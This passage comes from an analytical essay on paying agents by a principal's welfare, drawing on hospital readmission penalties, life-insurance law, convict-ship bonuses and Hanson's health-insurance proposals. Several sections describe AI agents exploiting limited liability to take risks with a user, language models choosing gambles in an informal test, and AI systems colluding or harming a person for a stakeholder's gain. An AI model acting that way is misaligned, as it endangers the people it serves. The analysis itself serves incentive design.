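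### Losses that end with the relationship

Limited liability can also make it profitable for an agent to gamble with a person's life. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop, and the principal bears any loss beyond that point.

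In the main example, an AI assistant answers a user's questions, and the user's satisfaction determines the assistant's budget. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can choose among three responses.

| Response | Possible results | Expected value to the user | Expected value to an agent with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
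| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left, the agent can lose at most 10, so the difference between −20 and −100 doesn't matter to it. It chooses the extreme answer, though the moderate one would be better for the user. Increasing the penalty for the worst result has no effect for the same reason. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the designer's only remedy is to raise the reward for outcomes that come from a safe action, such as the neutral one here, which works only if a safe action exists.

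An agent with a small budget becomes cautious when many rounds of the relationship remain, because stopping would mean losing all its later rewards.

The same logic applies to a provider that has $30 in escrow and one month left on the woman's contract. A safe drug is certain to earn it $10. A riskier one has a 90% chance of earning it $40 and a 10% chance of killing her, in which case it loses the escrow. The provider expects 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $30 = $33 from the riskier drug, and would choose the safe one only if it stood to lose more than $260 when she died. If the contract had five years left and was worth a further $600 to the provider, the safe drug would be better for it, at $610 against $573. The danger is therefore greatest near the end of a contract, when the provider has little future income to lose.

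Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five older language models on a gamble. Each model started with $1 and had to choose between a certain gain of $1 and a coin toss that would win or lose $10. The game ended when the money ran out. Given plenty of time to think, all three reasoning models took the coin toss when there were three rounds to play and the certain dollar when there were ten. The two models without reasoning always took the certain dollar, as did the reasoning models when told to answer fast. The test was informal, with no statistics, and the prompt asked the models to maximise their returns. It shows that the models could work out the advantage of limited losses, but it is weak evidence about whether they would risk a person's life for it.

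### Hospitals and patients who cannot return

The largest body of human evidence concerns American hospitals. Medicare began publishing hospitals' readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia in 2009, and Congress added a financial penalty in 2010 by creating the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, according to *Mandated report* (2018) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The penalties began in October 2012 and now cover more conditions. They can take up to 3% of a hospital's normal Medicare payment, according to Healthcare Dive.

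The economist Atul Gupta sets out Medicare's formula for penalizing readmissions in his *Online Appendix* (2020). For each condition, Medicare compares a hospital's readmissions over three years with the expected number. A hospital pays in proportion to any excess but gets no bonus for falling below the expected number. A patient who dies at home cannot be readmitted. In 2006, about 23% of heart failure patients returned within 30 days, so a death soon after discharge lowered the hospital's count by roughly 0.23 readmissions on average. The formula could lead to harm without anyone at the hospital wanting a patient to die, if staff sent home some returning patients who needed a bed.

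*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2018) reports the pattern we would expect from this incentive. The researchers, a medical group that doesn't include the economist, followed 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals from 2006 to 2014. Adjusted for the patients' risks, readmission within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once the penalties applied. Over the same time, deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and deaths within a year from 31.3% to 36.3%.

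This compares earlier patients with later ones, so anything else that changed in those years could explain the rise. In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) tried to allow for existing trends. They divided 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015 into four periods, two before the programme's announcement and two after it. Among heart failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of discharge was already rising before the announcement, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the three increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. The excess came mainly from patients who died without being readmitted, which is consistent with hospitals turning people away.

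However, deaths after heart attacks declined when the programme was announced. And when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, rather than within 30 days of discharge, they found no significant increase under the penalties for any of the three conditions.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) made the main challenge in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*. They objected that Gupta and colleagues had relied on hospitals that volunteered for a registry, and instead used records of everyone in traditional Medicare, about nine million stays. They tested whether the trend in monthly death rates changed when the programme was announced or when the penalties began. Deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007 for heart failure and since 2006 for pneumonia, and neither trend changed significantly at either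 date. Deaths in hospital fell over the whole period. When deaths in hospital and in the next 30 days were counted together, risk-adjusted mortality fell for all three conditions, so some of the increase after discharge may be deaths that would previously have happened in hospital.

For heart failure, the two large studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues found that the monthly rise went from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points after the announcement. Over the 30 months before the penalties began, the extra 0.006 a month adds up to 0.18 points, close to the 0.22 that Wadhera and colleagues attribute to the announcement, though the two calculations aren't quite comparable. The uncertainty range in the Khera study runs from slightly below zero to 0.015 a month, so it doesn't rule out harm of about the size the Wadhera study reports. The studies disagree on pneumonia,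 since the trend in the Khera study flattened slightly.

A better test compares hospitals that faced strong penalties with hospitals that faced weak ones, because other changes in medicine should have affected both. *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) makes this comparison. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and deaths from heart attacks fell. An earlier version with the same title estimated 5% fewer readmissions and 3% fewer deaths within 30 days. But better care accounted for only about half of the decrease in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively.

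Readmissions for heart failure also fell in the veterans' health system, which faced no penalties, but deaths there didn't show a similar decline, according to AJMC's *Hospital Readmissions for Heart Failure Drop, Mortality Does Not Among Veterans*. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that deaths after heart attacks were 1.5 percentage points below the projected rate among Black patients and matched it among white patients. AJMC's *Postdischarge Mortality Remains Unchanged Despite Advances in Heart Failure Care* reports that survival after a first stay for heart failure improved modestly from 2013 onward, while the penalties were in force.

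MedPAC saw "no compelling evidence" that the policy had raised mortality and called for its expansion, according to the American College of Cardiology's *MedPAC Report Calls For Expansion of Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018). But MedPAC also listed a flaw, according to Relias Media's *MedPAC Urges Changes to Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*: hospitals with lower heart failure mortality tend to have higher readmission rates. This can happen without any gaming, because a hospital that keeps very sick patients alive has more of them to readmit. *A Decade of Observing the Hospital Readmission Reductions Program* (Figueroa and Wadhera, 2022), however, calls the policy ineffective and proposes retiring it.

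The evidence doesn't establish that the programme killed people, and the programme may have saved some heart attack patients. An increase in deaths among heart failure patients remains possible. There is stronger evidence that hospitals became choosier about readmitting patients, which could cause deaths. A simple change would be to penalise hospitals for any patient who dies or returns within 30 days, so that a death no longer improves the count.

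### Inheritance, insurance and the cost of care

The hospitals received no payment when a patient died, but some financial claims do pay out at a death or end a cost. These are opposite stakes, claims that gain when the principal does worse. The woman might leave the provider money in her will, on the advice of an assistant that handles her paperwork. The provider might insure her life. Or it might have sold her lifetime service for a single payment of $6,000, so that every month she lives costs it $40 and brings in nothing. Even a well-designed payoff based on her welfare can be too small to matter beside one of these stakes.

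Arrangements in which one person gains from another's death are common and usually harmless. In 1965 a French lawyer agreed to pay Jeanne Calment, who was 90, a monthly sum for life in exchange for her flat after her death. She lived to 122 and outlived him. He stood to gain a lot if she died early, but he also had a conscience and strong reason to fear arrest if he harmed her. It is unclear how far either restraint would apply to an AI agent.

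In England, the Life Assurance Act 1774 restricted bets on other people's lives, which it described as "a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act makes a life insurance policy void unless the person it benefits has an insurable interest in the life, which roughly means they would lose money if the insured person died. It also limits the payment to the value of that interest. A lender owed £1,000 can insure the borrower's life for £1,000 and break even if the borrower dies, but a stranger can't insure the borrower's life.

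The Act has a gap. Since an 1854 decision, English courts have required the interest to exist only when the policy begins. If a provider expects to earn $600 from the rest of a contract and insures the woman's life for that amount, it would roughly break even if she died at the start. When only $50 of those earnings remains, her death would leave it $550 better off. American law allows something similar. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), a man who needed money for an operation had sold his life insurance policy to a doctor for $100, and the Supreme Court upheld the sale.

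American courts have also held insurers liable. In a 1957 Alabama Supreme Court case, a woman had insured her two-year-old niece with three companies and then poisoned her. The court upheld damages against the companies for selling policies to someone with no insurable interest in the child's life.

A separate rule prevents killers from inheriting. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), 16-year-old Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, who was about to change his will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court held that he couldn't profit from his crime. English courts apply the same principle to insurance money as well, and since 1982 they have been able to relax it in cases other than murder.

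Both rules would partly help with AI agents. The insurable interest rule restricts stakes in a person's death before anyone has acted, so it doesn't depend on proving what caused the death. But it covers only insurance, and wouldn't apply to a lifetime service contract or to negative training rewards that end when the person dies. The rule that killers can't inherit from their victims applies only after a wrongful killing that somebody can prove. If a frail 78-year-old woman died after a provider's system failed to mention a drug interaction, the provider would probably keep what she left it in her will.

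### Paying for every month alive

A designer who notices these dangers may pay the agent for keeping the principal alive. Adding 5 to each monthly score does this, but it creates the opposite problem. Suppose the principal is dying and refuses a ventilator that would give her 24 more months, each with a score of −2 before the addition. The provider earns $720 if she accepts treatment and nothing if she dies. The provider therefore has a reason to press her to accept, to not mention hospice care, or to delay telling the hospital that she signed a refusal years ago.

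People have a right to refuse treatment even when refusal means death. In 2002 the English High Court ruled that a hospital had acted unlawfully by keeping a paralysed woman, known as Ms B, on a ventilator against her wishes. The doctors had ethical objections to switching it off, so the case shows how hard it can be to get a refusal respected even when there is no financial reason to ignore it.

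Targets with a deadline create a similar pressure. A hospital that the public judges by deaths within 30 days of admission has a reason to keep a dying patient on machines until day 31. The incentive to prolong life is also strongest where the proxy for welfare is crudest, as when the payoff depends only on whether her heart is beating and not on her pain or her wishes.

### Three ways to repair the payoff

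The simplest fix is to shift the scale. The other two are to make the agent indifferent to the principal's death and to charge it a penalty if she dies. The table shows the effect of each under a two-year contract when she would score −2 every month.

| Payoff | She lives 24 months | She dies at once | The agent does better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −48 | 0 | She dies |
| Add 5 to every month | 72 | 0 | She lives, even if she refuses treatment |
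| Indifference | −48 | −48 | Neither |
| Penalty of 100 at death | −48 | −100 | She lives, even if she refuses treatment |

Shifting the scale requires no forecasts and protects against every case in which the agent would gain by ending a run of negative scores. But c sets how bad life has to get before death counts as better, and no single number can be right for everyone. With c = 2, the agent would be neutral about her two years at −2, but would gain from the death of someone at −3 who badly wanted to live. With c = 5, it would never gain from stopping the scores, but would resist almost every refusal of treatment. Shifting also doesn't solve the problem of survivor averages, and it may fail if the agent can move on to a better-paying client.

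Indifference means giving the agent, at her death, the payoff it would have received had she lived. AI safety researchers have proposed a similar device to stop agents from resisting shutdown. The agent then has no reason to hasten her death or to oppose her refusal of treatment, but it also has no reason to protect her life. It won't spend even a cent on an extra check whose only benefit is preventing deaths. And if the provider receives the $720 without having to serve her, it saves the cost of serving her and again gains from her death, so the payer must subtract that cost too.

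The agent can also exploit the forecast. If the payer expects the principal to score 3 a month but the agent knows that she will score −2, the agent gains 120 points if she dies, which is the forecasting error of 5 points a month over 24 months. As with baselines, the problem is that the agent knows something the payer doesn't.

A penalty at death gives the agent a reason to protect her, and the economist Robin Hanson has proposed a kind of health insurance built on this idea. The penalty has to exceed anything the agent could gain from her death, and somebody has to be able to collect it. The penalty also makes old and sick people expensive to serve. If 4% of clients her age die each year anyway, a $10,000 penalty costs the provider an average of $400 per client per year. The payer can return the $400 as a fixed credit, so that only deaths above the expected number cost the provider money.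 The credit must not depend on how long she lives, or it becomes another payment for every month alive.

The penalty still punishes the agent for respecting a refusal of treatment. A reasonable compromise is to penalize it for deaths in general, but to treat a death as neutral when the principal has made an informed decision to refuse treatment. The provider could then escape the penalty by presenting a death as one she had chosen, so a doctor with no stake in the payment should confirm her decision with her before treatment stops.

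## Making the agent lose when the principal dies

An agent that must pay when its principal dies has a reason to keep her alive, but whoever receives the money gains by her death. British officials dealt with a small version of this problem in the 1790s, when they began paying some convict shippers for each convict who reached Australia alive.

### Convicts embarked and convicts landed

For the First Fleet, which sailed in 1787, the government hired ships by the month and paid separately for the convicts' food, according to Botany Bay Men's *Transportation Contracts* (2024). *Contracts and convicts* (Donaldson, 2017) reports that 5.4% of the convicts died. The contractor, William Richards, bought better food than his contract required, partly because he hoped to win later voyages.

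That fleet was expensive, so for the second one the government took the lowest bid. *Convict Transportation in the Age of Abolition, 1787-1807* (Darwin, 2016) records that it paid the slave-trading firm Camden, Calvert & King £17 7s 6d for each convict who boarded. The firm could also sell any leftover food. A convict who died in the first week therefore brought in the full fee and left months of rations to sell. Of about 1,000 convicts, 267 died at sea and at least 150 more soon after landing. Donaldson points to other terms that made things worse. The contract set heavy fines for escapes, so the crews held troublesome prisoners in leg restraints made for the slave trade. It did not provide for stops, so the ships called at only one port for fresh food.

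*John Hunter* (Sturgess, 2026) reports that in June 1791 the Home Secretary, Henry Dundas, asked the Treasury to consider paying by results. The Treasury doubted that contractors would accept so much risk and suggested a flat rate plus a bonus for every convict landed alive. Richards was willing to take such a contract, and fewer than 1% of the convicts on his ship, the *Boddington*, died in 1793. On the *Surprize*, in 1794, the bonus went to the master and the surgeon instead of the contractor. Each received a guinea per convict landed alive, or £87 3s for 83 convicts.

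Economists often present this story as a success for incentives. Macmillan's *Big Idea One*, a textbook chapter, quotes the remark that the new system "secured to every poor man who died at least one sincere mourner". Econlib's *Incentives Matter* credits the bonus alone and reports that only one of 322 convicts died on the first three ships to sail under it. The later figures, mostly from Sturgess, fit this account less well.

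| Voyages | Arrangement | Convicts who died |
|---|---|---|
| First Fleet, 1787–88 | Monthly hire of ships, food paid separately | 5.4% |
| Second Fleet, 1790 | Flat fee per convict embarked | About 27% at sea |
| Three ships in 1793 | Pay partly by convicts landed alive | 0.3% |
| 1796–1800 | Bonuses for masters and surgeons, first inspections | 8.2% |
| 1801–1805 | Bonuses, inspections and formal instructions | 3.1% |
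| After the Napoleonic Wars | Naval surgeons in charge of convicts' health | 0.8% |

If the bonus had been enough, mortality should have been low from 1796 to 1800, but Sturgess, Rahman and Argyrous (2017), in *Convict Transportation to New South Wales, 1787–1849*, found that a large fall came only in 1800, after the government began to supervise ships' surgeons more closely. Sturgess gives most of the credit to Jeremiah Fitzpatrick, an Irish surgeon and former inspector of prisons who took over the inspection of convict ships in 1795. Fitzpatrick altered the convicts' quarters to improve the airflow, lobbied for ventilators and water purifiers, and advised surgeons on good management. He also brought back the surgeons' bonuses, so we can't use the mortality figures to separate the effect of pay from the effect of inspection.

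The bonus changed under Fitzpatrick. Darwin describes Fitzpatrick's 1801 instructions, which required masters and surgeons to get a certificate of good conduct from the governor of New South Wales before they could collect their money. A surgeon who left the required details out of his diary got nothing. The government now paid for care it could check as well as for the number of people who arrived alive.

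A bonus also doesn't help when the agent doesn't know how to prevent the harm. Typhus killed many of the convicts, and nobody knew until 1909 that lice spread it. In November 1798 the *Hillsborough* took on 90 men from a prison ship with an outbreak. The inspectors sent 13 of them back sick, and another 34 died on the voyage. Once they were at sea, even a captain who wanted his bonus could have done little for them. The government could have delayed the voyage, but that would have cost money in wartime. When Fitzpatrick returned sick men on his own authority, officials told him not to do it again without the Home Secretary's approval.

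The slave trade is a grimmer warning that an agent with a stake only in a person's survival may treat her terribly while she lives. Captains of slave ships earned commission on the people they delivered alive, and after 1788 an Act of Parliament added £100 for a captain who lost no more than 2% of his captives and £50 for no more than 3%. One captain, Hugh Crow, recalled in his memoirs that he and others often laughed at this bounty, because he believed captains already had every financial reason to keep their captives alive. Yet slave ship captains ran some of the cruellest voyages in history.

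When the master and the surgeon each earned a guinea per survivor, the Treasury saved two guineas whenever a convict died. That was too little to tempt anyone in London to starve a prisoner. But the government decided how many convicts to put on each ship and whether to send sick ones, so it could affect their survival even from a distance.

Jeremy Bentham planned a larger stake for the Panopticon, the prison he hoped to run under contract. *The Rationale of Punishment* explains that the state would estimate how many prisoners would normally die in a year and give the contractor a set sum for each expected death. At the end of the year, he would pay back a similar sum for every prisoner who had died or escaped. With 20 expected deaths at £50 each, he would receive £1,000. He would keep £250 if 15 died and lose £500 if 30 died. The allowance serves the same purpose as the fixed credit that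 made old and sick clients affordable under the earlier $10,000 penalty. Here too the state gains from extra deaths, and Bentham relied on publicity to prevent abuse, with magistrates free to enter at any hour and the public at set times.

### Buying life insurance from the doctor

Robin Hanson's version lets each person choose how much the agent loses. In *Buy Health, Not Health Care*, Hanson (1994) complains that patients want a long and healthy life but pay for attention from specialists. He suggests that a patient buy life insurance from the organisation that provides her medical care. That organisation pays for all the care it recommends, and also pays out if she dies.

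Suppose a treatment costs $3,000 and lowers a patient's risk of dying this year by 1 in 1,000. If her insurer owes $200,000 at her death, the treatment reduces its expected payout by only $200, so the insurer has no financial reason to provide it. If the insurer owes $10 million, the expected payout falls by $10,000, which is more than the treatment costs. The insurer breaks even at a policy of $3 million. A patient who values her own life at $10 million would want this treatment, but she gets it only if her policy is at least that large.

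She can insure against other harms in the same way. Disability insurance gives the insurer a reason to keep her able-bodied, and she can also buy insurance against disfigurement or pain, though Hanson admits that pain might be hard to measure.

Large policies create two problems. First, the 78-year-old woman with the AI assistant might have a 4% chance of dying this year, so a $10 million policy would cost her about $400,000 in premiums. Most of that would be a waste to her, since she probably has nobody she wants to leave $10 million to. Second, a relative who stood to inherit it would have a very strong reason to want her dead.

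Hanson therefore brings in a third party, which he calls a medical defense club. The club pays the premium and receives the payout if she dies. She pays the club a fee, which he calls a copayment. The club expects to get most of the premium back through payouts, so the fee can be far smaller than the premium.

### Three loss functions

A short model in the paper's appendix shows how large the policy should be and what she ends up paying. Let k stand for each way and time in which she might die or become disabled. Then q_k is the probability of that harm, H_k is how bad it would be for her in money, and I_k is what the insurer must pay if it happens. She makes efforts x_i to stay healthy, such as exercise, and the insurer makes efforts w_j, such as giving drugs or advice. All of these count in dollars. The premium is f and her fee to the club is c. Each party wants to make its own expected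 loss as small as possible:

patient's loss = Σ q_k H_k + Σ x_i + c

insurer's loss = Σ q_k I_k + Σ w_j − f

club's loss = −Σ q_k I_k − c + f

The patient's loss doesn't include I_k because she isn't the beneficiary. The insurer loses I_k when she is harmed, and the club gains the same amount.

She first announces how much insurance she wants. At least two insurers then bid to offer the lowest premium, and at least two clubs bid to offer the lowest fee. Finally, she and the insurer each choose how much effort to make, and neither can see the other's effort.

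Competition drives profits to zero. The insurer's premium must then equal its expected payout plus the cost of care:

f = Σ q_k I_k + Σ w_j

The club pays that premium and expects to receive Σ q_k I_k, so it needs only the difference from the patient:

c = f − Σ q_k I_k = Σ w_j

She therefore pays exactly the cost of her care, however large the policy is. Substituting this into her loss gives Σ q_k H_k + Σ x_i + Σ w_j, which is the loss she would face if she were her own doctor and paid for everything herself. She wants the insurer to choose the care that minimizes this sum.

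The insurer, however, looks only at its own payouts. It keeps adding care until the last dollar spent lowers its expected payout by one dollar:

Σ (dq_k/dw_j) I_k = −1

If she were her own doctor, she would stop when

Σ (dq_k/dw_j) H_k = −1

The two conditions match when I_k = H_k for every harm, so she does best by insuring herself for exactly what each harm would cost her. With a smaller policy, the insurer skips care she would think worth buying. A policy that is too large, such as $20 million, would make it buy a $15,000 treatment that lowers her risk of death by 1 in 1,000, even though that reduction is worth only $10,000 to her and she would pay the $15,000 through her fee.

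The table applies this to the earlier treatment, which lowers her risk of death this year from 4% to 3.9%.

| Policy | Insurer treats her? | Premium | Club's expected payout | Her fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | No | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| $10 million | Yes | $393,000 | $390,000 | $3,000 |

With the larger policy, she pays $3,000 for a reduction in risk worth $10,000 to her. She also has as much reason as before to look after herself, because neither she nor her family receives anything if she dies.

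Once she has paid the fee, she might want unlimited care. The insurer won't provide that, but it has a reason to provide the amount she would have chosen when she signed. The payoff is welfare-ordered if the cost of care counts as part of her loss.

The proof assumes that all insurers are equally good and that everyone knows how effort affects risk. These assumptions poorly fit a woman dealing with an AI system with more medical knowledge than she has. Hanson says he hasn't worked out a full version in which the parties know different things. He thinks the cheapest insurer would still win the contract, and that the club needs to know only the expected payout, which it could estimate from the insurer's past forecasts.

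The insurer gains by exaggerating her risk in those forecasts. If it convinces the club that she has a 4.5% chance of dying, the club will expect to receive $450,000 and will agree to pay a higher premium, while the insurer still expects to pay out only $390,000. This need not harm the patient's care, but clubs that lose money this way won't stay in business. Hanson would have patients choose among insurers whose published records show how accurate and how biased their earlier estimates were.

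Limited liability is a problem here too, because a small AI provider couldn't pay $10 million when the woman dies. Hanson wants the insurer to have reinsurance, where another company covers some of its losses. But if the reinsurer covers most of the loss from each death, the insurer loses most of its financial reason to keep her alive, though it still makes the medical decisions. Reinsurance would have to protect the insurer against an unusually bad year without covering ordinary deaths.

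### The stake against her moves to the club

In Hanson's arithmetic, the patient keeps a 100% interest in her own life, the insurer acquires another 100%, and the club holds minus 100%. Somebody still gains a dollar for every dollar the insurer loses at her death, and the design is only meant to give that gain to somebody who can't act on it.

The club's stake in her death can also grow if she changes insurers. Suppose she switches after a year, but wanted the first insurer to have a reason to protect her long-term health. The first insurer then keeps its 100% interest, though it can no longer treat her, the new insurer gets its own 100%, and the club may hold minus 200%. On a $10 million policy, the club would gain $20 million by her death. Hanson would let the new insurer buy the old one's interest, which avoids this only if they can agree on a price.

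Under English law, the club would be gambling on her life, since it has no insurable interest in her. Hanson accepts that governments would first have to legalise such clubs, so other safeguards would have to replace the insurable-interest rule.

He suggests four safeguards, which a patient could combine. The club might be an open association with public meetings and amateur leaders who change often. Cryptography might hide her identity from the club. The club might be a distant organisation whose members promise never to set foot on her continent. Or she might split the stake among many clubs, so that none would gain much from her death.

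### Collusion, identification and AI systems

Murder is the obvious danger, but a quiet agreement between the insurer and the club seems more likely. Adding their two losses together shows why:

insurer's loss + club's loss = Σ w_j − c

If the two act as one, the insurance payments between them cancel and the contract becomes a flat fee again. They lose nothing if she dies, and every dollar they withhold from her care is profit.

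In the example, skipping the treatment saves the insurer $3,000 but raises its expected payout by $10,000, so on its own it would lose $7,000. The club would gain $10,000. If the club secretly pays the insurer $8,500 to skip the treatment, which the insurer can do just by not recommending it, each ends up $1,500 better off, and the patient runs an extra risk that she would have paid to avoid.

The insurer and the club need only a policy number to make this deal, so hiding the patient's name doesn't prevent it. Hiding them from each other would help more, for example by passing all payments through a clearing house, but the clearing house would have to be honest.

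Anonymity makes it harder for the club to harm her directly. But the club has to know the size of the policy and her estimated risk of dying, and it learns of her death when it collects the money. Someone patient enough might match those details to a real person, especially in a small town. The insurer also knows who she is and could sell her name. And if she dies in suspicious circumstances, the police need to be able to find out who profited, so a court or regulator would have to hold a record that the club can't see.

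Distance was a stronger safeguard in 1994 than it is now. A club on another continent could send her false medical advice, interfere with a pharmacy's computers or pay someone nearby to harm her. A promise not to travel would hardly restrict an AI system acting for the club, because it could do all of this remotely. If its only instruction was to increase the club's returns, it might also harm her without any member intending it.

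Splitting the stake works better against murder than against collusion. If 1,000 clubs each stand to gain $10,000, a club that spends $50,000 on arranging her death loses money. To make the secret deal about the treatment, the insurer would need payments of more than $7,000, and each club would offer at most $10, so it would have to reach agreement with at least 701 clubs. The safeguard depends on that much negotiation being too laborious, which it would be for people but might not be for AI agents. The stakes also may not really be separate if one company's AI system manages hundreds of the clubs.

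Pooling policies has a different weakness. Suppose a fund holds $10 million policies on a million people and has a million equal shareholders. Each shareholder gains only $10 from any one death. But if the annual death rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point, 1,000 more of the insured people die and the fund receives an extra $10 billion. So the fund would have a reason to lobby against clean air or a vaccination campaign.

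Capable AI advisers would also make it easier for open clubs with amateur leaders to conspire, though these clubs were supposed to be too clumsy for that. Hanson's model suggests a simple remedy, because the club has almost nothing to decide. A fixed formula can calculate its fee, which is the premium minus the expected payout, so the club could hold its stake passively, with no human or AI manager free to look for other ways to make money. The insurer and the club should also have different owners and use AI systems from different providers. Some risk of collusion would remain, and the rules would need an enforcer who could inspect both sides.

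Like any penalty at death, the scheme gives the insurer a reason to oppose a patient who refuses life-prolonging treatment. Hanson lets the patient choose different amounts for different ways of dying, so she could set the payment to zero for a death that follows an informed refusal confirmed by an independent doctor.

### Combining life and health insurance

A more modest step would be to sell ordinary life and health insurance together. *Buy Health Update*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, summarises research on this by the economists Ralph Koijen and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. They estimate that immunotherapies approved in the United States benefit life insurers by $9.8 billion a year, because insurers pay out later when customers live longer. But health insurers normally pay for treatment. The economists also identify treatments that patients often don't get, even though a life insurer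 could plausibly save money by paying for them.

More than half of Americans had life insurance in 2016. The average payment at death ranged from $101,000 to $278,000 across 12 groups defined by age and sex. This is far less than the value people place on their lives, which the post puts at roughly $2 million to $10 million. A treatment that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 would save the insurer an expected $101 to $278 on an average policy, while the patient might value it at $2,000 to $10,000. A combined insurer would therefore pay for some worthwhile treatments but refuse many others. It would also have no financial reason to pay for care that relieved pain or disability without prolonging life, unless the health policy required it to.

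Koijen and Van Nieuwerburgh asked 23 senior executives in the two industries why companies don't combine the products.

| Obstacle | Executives who named it |
|---|---|
| The two lines of business have always been separate | 70% |
| Regulators might be slow or reluctant to approve the product | 61% |
| It might limit insurers' ability to take account of existing illnesses | 52% |
| New products are hard to explain to customers | 43% |
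| Legal and reputational risk over which therapies the policy covers | 30% |

Hanson attributes three of these five mainly to regulation, and he traces the problem with existing illnesses to the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. He may be right about the approval process, but companies would still fear for their reputations if the rules were gone. A company that refused a therapy and then had to pay out on the patient's life would look careless, and one that refused it because the patient had little life insurance would look worse. The sample is also small, and the 23 executives were explaining why they hadn't done something, which gave them a reason to blame outside obstacles.

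Some companies do sell life and health insurance together. According to Overcoming Bias, their advertisements don't mention the incentive to keep customers alive, and the products probably don't create one. This leaves the central claim of the 1994 paper largely untested. The convict ships support it only weakly, because the agents earned a guinea per life and many other things changed at the same time as their pay.

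### Paying for healthy years

In a 2007 Cato Unbound exchange, Hanson proposed a scheme that covers the quality of life as well as its length. Each person has a health plan that pays all her medical expenses. Every year the government pays the plan according to her condition, for example $100,000 if she is healthy, $50,000 if she is disabled and $30,000 if she is in great pain. The payments stop when she dies.

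Inspectors judge her condition by visiting at random times, which somewhat reduces her privacy. If she is healthy for nine months of the year and in great pain for three, a single random visit gives the plan a 75% chance of $100,000 and a 25% chance of $30,000. The average is $82,500, the same as if someone had watched her all year. The plan can't make her look well just for the visit because it doesn't know when the visit will be. It could still keep her on strong painkillers all the time, so the inspectors would have to be hard to fool.

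The government sells the right to be a person's health plan to the highest bidder. If bidders expect the government to pay the plan $1 million over the rest of her life, and expect her medical care to cost $200,000, they will offer up to $800,000. At that price, the government spends a net $200,000, the expected cost of her care. The auction also removes the usual preference for easy clients, because a healthy person brings in more money but costs more to acquire. The plan therefore profits only by doing better for her than the other bidders thought possible. Because the plan pays in advance, the price works like a bond, and the plan can lose a large sum if she dies early, even though nobody fines it.

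Under a fixed schedule, the value of a life depends on how many healthy years the person can expect. If the 78-year-old could expect ten more, keeping her alive would be worth about $1 million to the plan, before interest and the cost of her care. Lowering her risk of death by 1 in 1,000 would then be worth only $1,000, so the plan wouldn't buy the $3,000 treatment. For a younger person with 40 healthy years ahead, the same reduction would be worth $4,000, and the plan would buy the treatment. Under the 1994 design, either of them could have chosen a $10 million policy and received it.

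The schedule also pays something for every year a patient is alive, including years in great pain, so the plan would have a reason to resist if a dying patient refused treatment. The buyer keeps the right to be a patient's plan "forever more" and may sell that right, which is worrying if she comes to distrust the plan.

Here the government has the opposite incentive, since it saves up to $100,000 a year when she dies. The proposal acknowledges this and relies on public monitoring to keep the government from harming anyone's health. Monitoring seems more likely to prevent a visible crime than the gradual underfunding of ambulances. For employers who offer medical cover, the proposal instead has a distant third party take on the yearly payments in return for an upfront sum, which brings back the problems of the club.

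Hanson has also suggested tax career agents, each of whom would own a share of the income tax that a particular person pays. The agent would earn more when that person earned more, and so would have a reason to give her good career advice and recommend her to employers. This needs no new opposite stake, because the government already gains when she earns more and would be giving part of that gain to somebody who can help her.

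But income is only one part of her welfare. Suppose she can earn $80,000 a year working 40 hours a week or $110,000 working 65, and the agent receives 10% of her income through her taxes. The agent gets $3,000 more a year if she works the longer hours, even if she would rather spend the extra 25 hours a week with her children. It would lose money if overwork made her too ill to work, so it has some reason to protect her health, but only as far as her health affects her earnings. After she retires, its share is worth little whether or not she is well.

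## How measuring welfare rewards the loss of privacy

Paying an agent according to a person's welfare requires somebody to observe her. Medicare's ACCESS trial collects blood pressure readings, Hanson's inspectors visit at random times, and the 78-year-old woman's assistant needs a score every month. An agent paid by that score has a reason to watch her more closely, because more data makes its pay reflect its work more accurately. It may also profit from what it learns, for example by selling the data, showing her advertisements, helping shops charge her more or putting pressure on her. Either incentive can exist without the other, since a provider may want a sensor in her bathroom even if her fee is its only income, and may sell what it knows about her even if that fee is flat.

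### What an extra measurement is worth

The woman's score depends on luck as well as the assistant's care. She may have a good month because the assistant helped her or because her granddaughter came to stay. To decide when more information would help the payer tell the difference, economists use the informativeness principle, which Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell each published in 1979. As Holmström explains in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), an additional signal improves a contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's actions that the existing measures don't. Even a very noisy signal that meets this condition helps, though the contract should give it little weight.

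The principle excludes some data. In Holmström's example, a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much damage the burglar does. The insurer should therefore charge the owner a fixed amount for any burglary and cover the rest. Similarly, if a log already shows that the assistant failed to check a prescription, how ill the woman became may add no information about how carefully it worked.

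But information about luck is useful too, because it helps the payer work out how much of the result the agent caused. If the payer knows that the woman's granddaughter visited, it can give the agent less credit for the good month. Information about her sleep, drinking, quarrels and bank balance could help in the same way, so the principle gives the payer some reason to record most of her life.

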